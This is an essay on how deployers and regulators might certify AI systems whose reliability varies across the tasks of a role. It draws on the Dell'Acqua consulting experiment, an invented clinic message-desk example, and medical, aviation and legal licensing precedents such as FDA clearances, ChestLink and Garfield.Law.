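# Certifying AI systems whose competence is uneven across the tasks of a role

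## Why an average score cannot settle what an AI system may do

Certifying an AI system means deciding what it may do. This decision is usually made by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank. A certificate records that a named version of the system may do certain work under certain conditions. When a public authority issues the certificate, it is a licence. The certificate includes the version because vendors replace the models behind their products, and test results for the old model then describe a model no longer in use. The conditions specify who reviews the system's output and how soon, and which cases the system must pass to a person (escalation).

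A task is a part of a job that someone can describe, assign and test separately, such as booking an appointment. A role is the whole job that the deployer would fill, including its many tasks and the judgement that connects them. A good clinic receptionist books the appointment but also notices that the caller is short of breath, which a list of tasks would probably leave out.

Employers can often judge whether a person can do a whole role from how well they do some of its tasks. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) points out that hiring concentrates on the skills that differ between candidates and takes for granted the basic perception, reasoning and communication that adults share. Employers cannot assume that an AI system has these basic abilities. It may draw on more factual knowledge than any person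 has and still be unreliable at something an employer would never think to test. Uneven competence means large differences in reliability between tasks that look similar to people; much of the literature calls this "jaggedness". People are uneven too, and professional licensing developed around the particular ways they are uneven. The essay *On Jaggedness* raises the worry that AI may be uneven in an alien way that existing institutions were never built to handle.

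### The consultants and GPT-4

The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 experiment that is now historical, since it used GPT-4 as OpenAI offered it that April. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and split them between two sets of work that senior people at the firm had designed to resemble real consulting work. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting it.

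In the first set, 385 consultants developed a shoe for a neglected market. They did 18 tasks, from brainstorming and market segmentation to writing a press release and an inspirational memo to staff. Three graders scored each answer from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those with GPT-4 and the instruction averaged 5.9. The AI users finished about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Consultants who had done badly on the baseline task gained most, but the better ones also gained.

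The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The right answer depended on details in the interviews, though the spreadsheet looked complete without them. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand. With GPT-4 the share was 70.6%, and with GPT-4 plus instruction it was 60%. Across the two AI groups combined, access to GPT-4 lowered the share by 19 percentage points.

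Graders who did not know the correct brand rated each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness, and they gave the AI users higher marks even when the recommendation was wrong. This matters when approving such a system, because a manager who judged the work by how well it read would have been most comfortable with some of the worst advice. The group that received instruction in prompting did worse on this case than the group with GPT-4 alone, although the difference was only marginally significant.

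The experiment has limits that people who cite it often leave out. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would fail it, adjusting it over several rounds of pretests, and they used only one such case. The result shows that tasks of this kind existed inside an ordinary consulting job, but not how common they were. The experiment also measured people who used AI, so part of the loss came from consultants who relied on a tool they were free to ignore. Even so, these were well-trained people doing familiar work with their bonuses at stake, and many of them still could not tell that the task was beyond the model's abilities.

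### Uneven competence in 2026

Models have improved enormously since then, and many of their weak spots, though not all, have gone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long people need to finish it. On its original measure, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR extended the measure in November 2026 with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential growth continued for some abilities, but that models did less well on the judgement tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than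 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The contrast is sharper within a single job. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI measured how its coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer) perform in its own research. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026) but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. A research engineer might well do both kinds of work in the same week. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help.

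Two months earlier, Kahn (2026) had reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, according to the company, its agents now do three days' work for every day's work its human researchers do. Like an average, that total does not show which parts of the work the agents do badly. These are one company's figures about its own tools and work, and they will not transfer to another workplace. The spread between 79% and 25% is still hard to dismiss, because the company had good reason to prefer more even results.

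In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the frontier agents' papers without much hesitation. One likely cause of the gap is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success and so works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since the first reasoning models of 2024, but cautions for the same reason that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

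Nearly all of this evidence concerns programming and AI research, the work that the people doing the measuring know best, and few of the trials are open-ended. We therefore can't infer from it how a system will do in a clinic. It does show that a large rise in average ability can leave wide differences between tasks, a result that Gans (2026) also derives in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. Changing supplier may not help much either. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on a set of basic cognitive capabilities and found more variation between capabilities than between model families.

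An AI system's weaknesses can change between versions even if its competence remains uneven. A new version may easily complete a task that its predecessor failed, and it may also fail at something its predecessor handled, so a deployer cannot simply forbid the tasks on last year's list of failures.

### Two hundred errors at a message desk

In this hypothetical example, where all figures are invented, a clinic wants an AI system to answer written messages from patients. The clinic receives 10,000 messages a year, of four kinds.

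| Kind of message | Cases a year | Correct | Errors a year | Share of all errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Administrative questions | 5,000 | 99.5% | 25 | 12.5% |
| Refill requests | 3,000 | 99% | 30 | 15% |
| Explanations of laboratory results | 1,500 | 97% | 45 | 22.5% |
| Urgent symptom reports | 500 | 80% | 100 | 50% |
| All messages | 10,000 | 98% | 200 | 100% |

The system averages 98%, which may well be better than the people who answer the messages now. But half of its 200 errors fall in the most dangerous 5% of cases, the urgent reports. An error there may leave a person with chest pain waiting for a reply, whereas an error in the top row may send someone to the clinic at the wrong hour. The urgent reports form a failure pocket, a group of similar cases on which a system fails far more often than its average suggests.

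The arithmetic behind the average explains how the pocket disappears. Each kind of message counts in proportion to its share of the traffic:

0.50 × 99.5% + 0.30 × 99% + 0.15 × 97% + 0.05 × 80% = 98%

Urgent reports carry a weight of 0.05. A system that got every one of them wrong would still score 94%.

Suppose a second vendor offers a system that correctly handles 97% of messages of every kind. It makes 300 errors a year, and a clinic that chooses by average score will reject it. But only 15 of its errors concern urgent reports, compared with 100 for the system with the better average.

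The average also depends on the mix of requests. If a bad winter doubles the urgent reports to 1,000 while administrative questions drop to 4,500, the original system's score falls to about 97%, though the system has not changed. Prunty and colleagues similarly argue that a high jumper's record of clearing 85% of all attempts is a poor guide to the next jump unless we also know the heights of the bar.

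The clinic still needs the total of 200 errors to plan for complaints and corrections. Comparing the system's average with the staff's would also be a sensible basis for the decision if every error did equal harm, the traffic never changed, and the clinic had to hand over the whole desk or none of it. The clinic could partly account for unequal harm by counting a missed emergency as heavily as a hundred wrong opening times. That would give it a better single score for the whole desk, but it still could not use the score to decide whether to hand over three kinds of message and keep the fourth.

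Each row of the table is also an average, so it can hide uneven performance too. The 80% on urgent reports might combine near-perfect handling of plainly described chest pain with frequent failure on patients who play down their symptoms. The clinic could split that row in two if it knew where to split it, and could keep splitting, but it would eventually run out of messages to test.

### Three positions and what divides them

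People who accept everything so far still disagree about what the clinic should sign. Under per-task certification, the clinic approves the system separately for each task and forbids everything else. It might let the system handle administrative questions and refills, but have urgent reports sent to a nurse. Under whole-role certification, the clinic approves the system for the role based on evidence about overall performance, such as how patients fare when the system runs the desk and when the staff do. Under staged entrustment, the clinic starts with a narrow scope and close review, then widens the scope or relaxes the review as results accumulate.

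The disagreement turns on four questions, and evidence bears on all of them.

- Can a deployer predict where the system will fail? A boundary around the wrong tasks protects nobody. Prunty and colleagues go so far as to rank predictability above reliability: they would sooner deploy a weaker system whose failures follow a pattern than a stronger one whose failures do not.
- What can a test show about the system at work? The clinic's table assumes that 99% on refill requests in a trial means 99% on refill requests in March, from real patients, with whatever prompts and software the clinic has set up by then.
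- Do good results on the tasks add up to a good role? A patient who asks for a refill and mentions, in the last line, that the tablets make her faint has sent a message that belongs in two rows of the table.
- Do the limits hold once the system is in use? A certificate may require a nurse to read every urgent report. The system has to recognise the report as urgent before it can pass it on, and the nurse has to go on reading with care after months in which almost everything was fine.

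## How professions limit what a licensed person may do

Professions faced a version of the clinic's problem long before AI. No doctor is good at everything, and patients usually can't tell what a particular doctor is bad at. American medicine handles this with several layers of permission. The state licence is extremely broad, and the permissions get narrower as the work gets closer to the patient.

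### A licence for the whole of medicine

Each US state licenses its own doctors. The Medical Board of California, for example, requires a degree from an approved medical school, passes in all the required exams, and a period of postgraduate training: 12 months for graduates of US and Canadian schools, 24 for everyone else. Doctors in training usually hold a permit that covers only supervised work within their residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, according to FSMB's *About Physician Licensure*. (The FSMB is the Federation of State Medical Boards, to which the licensing bodies belong.)

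A full medical licence places almost no limits on which fields a doctor may practise in. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Medical board opinion on practice drift* (2023), which adopts a 2016 statement by the federation, describes a "general undifferentiated license" that lets doctors expand, narrow or change their field. A psychiatrist who takes up cosmetic surgery is still within the licence. The North Carolina Medical Board points out that this form of licence is older than modern specialisation, and no doctor today could practise every discipline it covers.

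The psychiatrist has a duty to offer only treatments that he or she can provide competently, and to train before moving into a new field. North Carolina adds a sanction. Under the NC Medical Board's *Physician Practice Drift* (2011), the board judges care by the standards of the relevant specialty, whatever the doctor trained in. If the psychiatrist performed surgery, the board would therefore apply the standard for surgeons. But a board generally applies such a standard after something has gone wrong. New Mexico's opinion encourages boards to ask doctors about their areas of practice when they renew their licences, which suggests that boards do not always know what kinds of medicine their licensees practise.

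Regulators can write exclusions into a medical licence. California offers a limited licence to doctors who qualify for a full licence but cannot safely practise some aspects of medicine because of a disability. The state does not ask other doctors to list the areas of medicine in which they are weak.

### Scope of practice for nurse practitioners and physician assistants

Nurse practitioners are nurses with graduate training who diagnose and treat patients. Physician assistants practise medicine under an agreement with physicians. State law sets a scope of practice for each profession, which defines the services its members may provide and under what supervision.

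The American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *State Practice Environment* (2026) sorts the states into three groups. In "full practice" states, nurse practitioners evaluate patients, order and interpret tests, and prescribe drugs, including controlled substances, under the authority of the nursing board alone. "Reduced practice" states require a career-long agreement with another health provider or limit the settings in which nurse practitioners may do some of this work. "Restricted practice" states require career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another provider. Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) counts 27 states and Washington, D.C., in the first group, 12 states in the second and 11 in the third.

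A nurse practitioner who moves from Arizona to Texas goes from full to restricted practice, although her training, record and competence are the same. Legislatures set these limits for many reasons besides competence, so a scope-of-practice rule is poor evidence of what the people under it can do. A deployer who copied one for an AI system would be adopting limits shaped partly by politics.

Washington State's rules for physician assistants depend more on experience. Under the version of state law *RCW 18.71A.030* that took effect in January 2025, a physician assistant with fewer than 4,000 hours of clinical practice after graduation (about two years of full-time work) must work under a physician's supervision. After that, the assistant may work in collaboration with a physician if at least 2,000 supervised hours were in the chosen specialty. An assistant who later changes specialty must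 complete another 2,000 hours under supervision, regardless of total experience.

A physician assistant can do 4,000 hours of mediocre work, so the hours alone don't establish competence. Under the statute, the assistant and the physician or employer decide at the workplace which procedures the assistant may do and with how much autonomy. Most states take a similar approach. KFF's *Physician Assistant Scope of Practice Laws* (2021) lists 40 jurisdictions that let the practice site determine an assistant's scope.

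### Hospital privileges

A licensed surgeon who joins a hospital cannot operate there until the hospital grants privileges, which are permissions to do particular kinds of work. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets conditions for hospitals in the Medicare programme, explained the process to its inspectors in *Requirements for Hospital Medical Staff Privileging* (2004).

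The hospital first lists the privileges available to each category of practitioner. The list may contain only work that most people in the category can do and that the hospital can support. The medical staff then examine the individual's qualifications and demonstrated competence for every privilege requested. CMS does not allow them to assume competence. If a surgeon is not competent at one procedure, the hospital removes only that procedure from the surgeon's list. A licence or specialist certificate alone is not enough to earn any privilege. The hospital's governing body makes the final decision, and the staff must repeat the appraisal at least every 24 months. For surgery, CMS (2015) also requires a roster of what each practitioner may do.

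The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires them to monitor a practitioner for a period after granting any new privilege. Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* allows no exemption for certification, documented experience or reputation. The monitoring must use the practitioner's work at the hospital that granted the privilege, and results from elsewhere may only supplement it. A clinic that applied the same rule to AI would test the system on its own patients and use a vendor's results from other clinics only as supplementary evidence.

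It is much less clear how well all this detects bad practitioners. Donnelly, Podberesky and colleagues studied the routine review that continues after a hospital has granted privileges. They asked leaders of six large health systems how many clinicians had lost privileges, or had them limited, in 2022 because of data from that review alone. None of the 12,854 clinicians had, according to a law firm's summary, *Review of the Article*. The labour cost about $50 per clinician a year, or nearly $79 million nationally. The firm represents doctors in privilege disputes, so it has an interest in this result, and the Joint Commission has defended the reviews as essential for early detection. Hospitals did find problems through complaints and incident reports, so the result suggests that they learn about dangerous clinicians mostly when somebody speaks up, and seldom from the statistics.

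### Entrustable professional activities

Trainees need limits that change as they learn. In 2005, Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed setting these limits by dividing professional work into entrustable professional activities, units that a supervisor can hand over completely once a trainee has shown the competence to do them unsupervised. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) gives examples ranging from taking a patient's temperature to managing patients with cataract or running an inpatient service.

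To be entrusted to someone, an activity has to be a real contribution to care, one that "does not have to be checked again". If a supervisor always reviews a student's list of possible diagnoses before anyone acts on it, making the list is a useful exercise, but the task has not been entrusted to the student. By that standard, a clinic where a nurse approves every AI draft has not yet entrusted the task of answering messages to the system.

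Entrustment has five levels of supervision:

1. The trainee watches.
2. The trainee does the work with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does the work alone, with a supervisor quickly available.
4. The trainee works unsupervised.
5. The trainee supervises more junior trainees.

A trainee's supervision level applies to one activity, so the same trainee may be at level 4 for drawing blood and level 2 for a difficult delivery. A full description of an activity states its limits, what can go wrong, what evidence is needed to grant permission, and how long that permission lasts if the trainee stops practising. Permission may also depend on the setting. An obstetrics trainee who works unsupervised in a general hospital may need closer supervision after moving to a referral centre where nearly every case is complex.

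At the medical school in Utrecht, most of the smaller activities in the clinical rotations require at least two recent satisfactory observations and two recent satisfactory discussions. In the discussions, the supervisor asks how the trainee would handle an unusual patient or an unexpected complication. One suggested question is "what will you do when you don't know what to do?" A committee reviews the evidence for more important decisions, and ten Cate and Taylor warn against substituting a count of assessments for its judgment. In colonoscopy, for example, trainees usually had to complete 140 supervised procedures before working independently, but Spier and colleagues found that it took 500 before all the trainees they studied reached a 90% success rate. Under the usual rule, some of those trainees would have started working independently far too early.

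Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, apply entrustment to AI tools in medical schools and point out where the analogy fails. An AI system does not learn from a supervisor's correction as a trainee does, and it may get worse without warning when the vendor updates the model. Supervision can still justify giving a system more freedom because the supervisor learns how well that version performs, though an update can make part of this knowledge obsolete.

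### The contrast with aviation

Aviation puts far more of the limits on the licence itself. In the United States, a pilot's certificate carries class ratings, so a pilot rated for single-engine land planes may not carry passengers in a twin-engine plane or a seaplane. To command a jet or any aircraft above 12,500 pounds, a pilot needs a type rating for that model. Flying in cloud requires an instrument rating. To carry passengers, a pilot must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

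Such narrow permissions work because a pilot can usually tell in advance which ones a flight needs. The aircraft's type is on its papers, and the forecast covers cloud. But pilots without an instrument rating sometimes fly into bad weather by accident, often with fatal results. A doctor has less to go on, since a consultation about tiredness may turn out ten minutes in to be about heart failure. The clinic's message desk is closer to the doctor's position than the pilot's, because nobody labels messages as urgent before they arrive.

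### Why a broad licence is tolerable for people

Hospital privileges do not restrict a doctor who works alone in a private office, so the broad licence may be the main safeguard against that doctor attempting an unfamiliar procedure. States accept this because they can assume a lot about the people who apply for a licence.

One assumption behind licensing exams is that a sample of a candidate's knowledge indicates the rest. An exam covers a small part of medicine, but human abilities tend to be correlated, and a candidate who can explain why kidney failure changes the dose of one drug can probably work it out for another. Doctors with higher scores do have somewhat better patient outcomes on average, but an individual doctor can pass and still practise badly.

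Alberta surveys doctors' colleagues and patients, and *Family physician practice visits arising from the Alberta Physician Achievement Review* examined reports on 51 family doctors and general practitioners whom assessors visited after the surveys flagged them. The assessors found problems with medical records in 90% of the practices, with patient assessment in 76%, and with treatment in 86%. Because these doctors had already been flagged, the percentages can't be generalized to all family doctors. They do show that a person can hold a licence and be poor at the basics of the job.

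The inference from a sample is weaker still for AI. Few engineers who could check training runs as well as OpenAI's agents would fail as often on inference code. Patil and colleagues expect a similar gap in medicine, where a model may pass exam questions but fail on local protocols, incomplete information or a patient's ambiguous story. They argue for this but did not measure it. A tester can give a model thousands more cases than any human candidate could sit through, but this helps only with the kinds of case the tester thought to include.

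Examiners, like employers, can also assume a good deal about candidates, because they share basic abilities and have trained in similar ways. No examiner checks whether a candidate understands that a patient who says "I'm fine" through clenched teeth may not be fine. AI systems also share a background, since developers train them on much of the same text, and a deployer may well learn something about one model from experience with another. But this background differs from that of human candidates, so somebody would have to work out which basics to add to an AI exam.

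A broad licence also relies on its holders to recognise what they cannot do and decline to do it. Ten Cate and Taylor list humility, which includes recognising one's limits and asking for help, among five qualities that justify trusting a trainee. Doctors are not fully reliable at this. New Mexico's opinion mentions economic and lifestyle pressures that push them into new fields, and ten Cate and Taylor note that surgeons may use robotic equipment at their own discretion after voluntary courses. Still, a doctor who has never performed brain surgery knows that and would be afraid to attempt it.

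A medical board presumes that surgeons will decline or escalate cases beyond their competence. An AI system may have no signal that a case is beyond its competence, or may have one that doesn't affect its answer. But developers can train models to decline or escalate, and a tester can measure how often a system does so by giving it difficult cases with known answers, which would be hard to arrange for a practising surgeon. The board's assumption could therefore hold for some AI systems, perhaps better than it does for some surgeons, but a deployer would need to establish that for each version.

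### One flaw in every copy

Doctors make different mistakes from one another, at least to some extent, and this protects patients in ways that a licensing board never has to think about. Suppose that two nurses read every urgent message at the clinic and that each misses 5% of them. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same message 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Two copies of one AI model might also miss 5% each, but the second copy will tend to miss the same messages as the first. The general formula is

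P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the chance that one reader misses a message and ρ is the correlation between the two readers' misses. With p at 5% and ρ at 0.5, both miss 2.6% of urgent messages, about ten times as many as two independent readers. At a correlation of 1, the second reader adds nothing.

Real copies would fall somewhat short of that, because a model's output usually varies from run to run and clinics give it different instructions. People's errors are not fully independent either. The shared training that makes a short exam sufficient also teaches doctors the same mistakes. For decades they blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, so a second opinion in 1975 would not have helped much. Researchers later showed that a bacterium caused most ulcers.

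Errors can also be correlated across clinics. Suppose one clinician in fifty misreads a certain way of describing a stroke. Fifty clinics with one clinician each would have about one such person, and the complaints would all be about that person. If all fifty clinics use the same AI model, either all of them have the flaw or none do. The expected number of missed strokes could be the same, but a flawed model would miss fifty times as many as one flawed clinician, and each clinic would see only its own few cases. Hospitals seem to find problem clinicians largely through complaints and incident reports. For a widely used model, those reports would be scattered among dozens of organisations unless somebody collected them.

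Because the clinics run copies of the same model, a vendor who corrects it after a missed stroke can also improve all fifty, while a clinician who learns from such a mistake improves only one practice. But the clinics would then be running a new version, and the correction may have broken something else.

### What punishment can do

State boards can fine doctors or suspend or revoke their licences, and this threat encourages care even among doctors they never investigate. It can also make doctors too cautious. In *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, a survey of about 120 physicians, 57% linked focused reviews to avoiding complex cases. The survey can't show how common this is, because it was small and its subject was likely to attract people with a grievance, but avoiding hard cases is a predictable response to a threat.

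An AI model has no career to protect, and Patil and colleagues point out that it carries no accountability for what it does. The threat has to deter the developer and the deployer, who can lose money and customers. Proposals to license AI as a practitioner, such as one described by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, would let a board put a model on probation, demand changes or suspend its licence. Suspension would remove the flaw from every clinic at once, but it would also shut down all fifty message desks. A board that knew the clinics had no one else to answer the messages might delay suspension longer than it would for a single bad doctor.

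## The case for certifying task by task

Per-task certification is convenient, though the main argument for it is about evidence. When one licence covers the whole message desk, a board can suspend it only by shutting the desk. If the clinics instead hold a separate certificate for each kind of message, the board can withdraw the one for explaining laboratory results while the desk keeps handling refill requests.

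Success at one task predicts success at another less reliably for an AI system than for a doctor. A clinic that has tested a system only on refill requests is therefore guessing if it also lets the system explain laboratory results, however well the system did on those requests. The clinic should approve the system only for the tasks it has tested and leave the rest to its staff.

The two mistakes a clinic can make also differ in how much harm they do. If it forbids a task that the system would have done well, the staff keep doing that task, and the clinic loses some savings until it tests the system. If it permits a task that the system does badly, patients may be harmed before anyone realizes the task needed testing. This argument assumes that the staff can handle the work. In a town with no nurse to read the messages, forbidding the system to read them means that nobody does, so forbidding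 the task does much more harm.

### Leaving out the urgent reports

At the clinic's message desk, per-task certification would let the system handle administrative questions, refills and laboratory results, while a nurse handles urgent symptom reports. The system would keep 9,500 of the 10,000 messages a year (95%), and the nurse would receive the other 500, about two each working day. If the system recognises every urgent report, its errors would fall from 200 to 25 + 30 + 45 = 100.

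She will make mistakes too. If she handles 95% of the urgent reports correctly, she makes 25 errors and the desk as a whole makes 125, still far fewer than 200. If she handles only 75% correctly, she makes 125 errors and the desk makes 225, so the patients would have been better off with the system, which handles 80% correctly. The clinic therefore needs to know how well its own staff do the work it is about to reserve for them, which it may never have measured.

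Exclusion helps here because the system is so uneven. The second vendor's system gets 97% of every kind of message right, and only 15 of its 300 errors are on urgent reports, so excluding those reports would remove only 5% of its errors. Exclusion helps more when a system's failures are concentrated in kinds of work that the clinic can identify.

### What goes on the certificate

"Approved for refill requests" is too vague to enforce. Suppose the system renews a pregnant patient's blood pressure tablets on the strength of a photograph of the packet. Nobody could say from those four words whether it had broken a rule. A usable certificate for the same task might look like this, with every detail invented:

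| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription with no change of drug or dose |
| Permitted inputs | Typed English messages from the patient portal; no photographs; no message that also mentions a symptom |
| Population | Adults who have seen a clinician here in the past year; no pregnant patients; nobody on blood thinners or lithium |
| Tools | May read the medication list and recent laboratory results; may send a renewal to the pharmacy; may not edit the record |
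| Autonomy | Sends renewals without prior approval; a pharmacist reviews 50 a week |
| Error limits | Unsafe renewal: 1 in 1,000. Needless refusal or delay: 1 in 100 |
| Version | The model, instructions and connected software in place on 1 March |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or at any change of version outside an agreed plan |
| All other cases | To the pharmacist, the same day |

Unsafe renewals and needless delays need separate error limits because their harms are so different. In the original table, the system makes 30 errors on 3,000 refills. Under a single limit of 1%, it would pass even if all 30 errors sent patients the wrong tablets. Under the two limits above, the clinic tolerates up to three unsafe renewals and about thirty needless delays a year.

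The certificate for a task also depends on how much autonomy the system has. A pharmacist can catch errors in prescription renewals that a system drafts for signature, so the clinic might accept a higher error rate from that system than from one that sends renewals directly. A discussion paper that the US Food and Drug Administration published in August (FDA, 2026) takes a similar approach to medical devices that use generative AI. It sorts devices by how independently they act and how much a wrong output would matter, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, which represents many of the companies concerned, supports the scheme in principle.

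Some of the other entries have precedents in the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which includes an example "model card", a kind of label for software. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA's human factors expectations*, the card would describe the part AI plays in the product's purpose and the model's inputs, outputs and limitations.

The version entry is the most awkward, because a vendor may update a model several times before the certificate expires. American law partly solves this problem for medical devices by letting a manufacturer file a predetermined change control plan with its application. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The planned changes must be specific, limited, verifiable and within the product's intended use, according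 to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. A change that the plan omits, or that fails the plan's tests, needs a new submission. The clinic could adopt a similar rule that lets a new version take over refills once it has passed the refill tests again.

An expiry date on a certificate is useful even if the model version never changes. Drugs come off the market and guidelines change, so the model's answers about them can become wrong.

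### One clearance, eleven tests

The FDA already approves medical software in roughly this way. The manufacturer states the device's intended use and the patients and conditions it is for, and the agency judges the evidence against that statement. Most AI products go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

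In January, the FDA (2026) cleared a single product that looks for 11 problems on CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and a fractured pelvis. The Israeli company Aidoc built it by adapting a foundation model, a large model that developers can tune for many different jobs. The clearance covers adults only. The software may flag a scan so that a specialist looks at it sooner, and it may show a low-quality preview, but it may not diagnose patients. It cannot move any scan down the queue, and clinicians remain responsible for viewing the full images.

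Aidoc received a single clearance, but it tested the 11 findings separately. For each finding, it compared the software's answers with those of three senior radiologists on 280 cases from six American sites, about half of them with the condition. Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the software flagged, ranged from 94% for obstructing kidney stones (9 of 150 missed) to 99.3% for spleen injuries (1 of 140 missed). If Aidoc had reported only a pooled sensitivity for all 11 findings, about 97%, hospitals could not have seen this difference.

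Aidoc also tested settings that trade missed cases against false alarms. The most sensitive setting missed 4% of kidney stones and raised false alarms on about 7% of scans without stones, while the least sensitive missed 12% and raised no false alarms. A hospital's own certificate would have to record the software's setting as well as its version, because changing the setting can triple the share of stones missed.

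In March, Aidoc obtained a separate FDA clearance for four more findings, including collapsed lungs and large aortic aneurysms, after again testing each on 280 cases. It still had to test these four, even though it had good results on eleven earlier findings and both products came from a foundation model and did the same kind of flagging. Another company's product flags seven findings on abdominal scans. Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* describes it as probably a generalist model inside a constrained "shell". The underlying model may be able to detect many more findings, but the cleared product offers only those the company has validated.

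These clearances are looser than the clinic's certificate in some respects. Aidoc had to meet the same minimum sensitivity and specificity, 80%, for every finding, although missing a bowel that has lost its blood supply is much worse than missing most kidney stones. A 510(k) clearance also has no expiry date, whereas a surgeon's hospital privileges come up for reappraisal at least every two years. The biggest gap is that the FDA regulates what a company may market but largely leaves the practice of medicine to doctors, who may lawfully use a cleared device for untested purposes. The hospital has to forbid those uses itself.

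### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

Aidoc's software can safely ignore a tumour because a radiologist will read the scan anyway. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, works without a radiologist. It received a European CE mark in 2022 as a Class IIb medical device, and Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes it as the first approved imaging software to make diagnoses on its own.

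Oxipit's ChestLink writes the final report on a chest X-ray only when it is highly confident that the image shows nothing abnormal, and leaves every other X-ray to the hospital's radiologists. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives two reasons for this limit. Radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, so there may be no agreed answer for software to reproduce. Radiologists also know the patient's history, while ChestLink has only the image. An older Oxipit product detects 75 different findings on chest X-rays, according to *Oxipit*, a page by Sectra, the imaging company that bought Oxipit in April 2026. For reporting without a doctor, Oxipit reduced these to the single conclusion that the X-ray shows nothing abnormal.

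Researchers in Finland ran ChestLink on 10,000 chest X-rays from primary care in the city of Oulu. Oxipit (2022) reported a sensitivity of 99.8%, a specificity of 36.4% and no missed critical findings. The software cleared a little over a third of the healthy patients and referred the rest because its confidence was too low. Oxipit estimates that up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care are normal. At 80%, ChestLink would report on about 0.364 × 0.80 = 29% of all the X-rays alone. This is its coverage, the share of cases that a system handles without escalation. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* describes a Danish group's test of ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. The group found that the software could report on up to 28% of the normal X-rays without a radiologist, and it found no major mistakes.

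ChestLink keeps its error rate low by leaving most of the work to radiologists. If 2,000 of 10,000 patients have something wrong, a sensitivity of 99.8% means that about four of them get a clean report. Radiologists may well miss more than that, but a hospital would have to compare them with ChestLink on its own patients. Oxipit's recommended rollout starts with a similar check. The hospital first runs the software on its old X-rays, then lets it draft reports under supervision, and only then lets it report alone.

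To report only on normal chest X-rays, ChestLink has to rule out every abnormality that would matter. Nobody sorts the X-rays for it first, so its own confidence determines which ones it may report on. The certificate wording that Oxipit quotes describes a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting", which would also fit a product that reported on pneumonia. A hospital that wanted to restrict ChestLink to normal X-rays would need that limit in writing somewhere else.

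### An AI law firm for small debts

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm that provides its services entirely through AI. The firm guides businesses through small claims proceedings as far as the trial. Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that it takes on unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Before authorising the firm, the SRA checked how it controls quality, protects confidential information and avoids conflicts of interest.

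Garfield does less than a solicitor normally would. It cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases, and it needs the client's approval before taking any step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The firm also planned closer oversight of the first claims. The £10,000 limit on claims further reduces the possible harm, because it caps the sum in dispute and the loser of a small claim rarely has to pay the other side's lawyers.

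A freelance consultant who used Garfield to pursue £7,000 in unpaid fees went to trial at Wandsworth County Court in May 2026. Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case* reports that the AI had helped prepare the court documents and witness statements, and a human barrister argued the case. Scottish Legal News' *AI law firm wins first court case after landmark trial* adds that the court found for the consultant and dismissed a counterclaim. One victory is very weak evidence of reliability, but it shows that a legal claim can succeed when an AI helps prepare the documents and a human argues the case in court.

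The SRA authorised a firm and its processes, and its announcement mentions neither a system version nor a permitted error rate. The SRA relies instead on solicitors who can lose their livelihoods. That may be enough while Garfield handles one kind of claim, but the firm is considering small housing disrepair claims next, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The facts of a disrepair claim are usually messier than those of an unpaid invoice.

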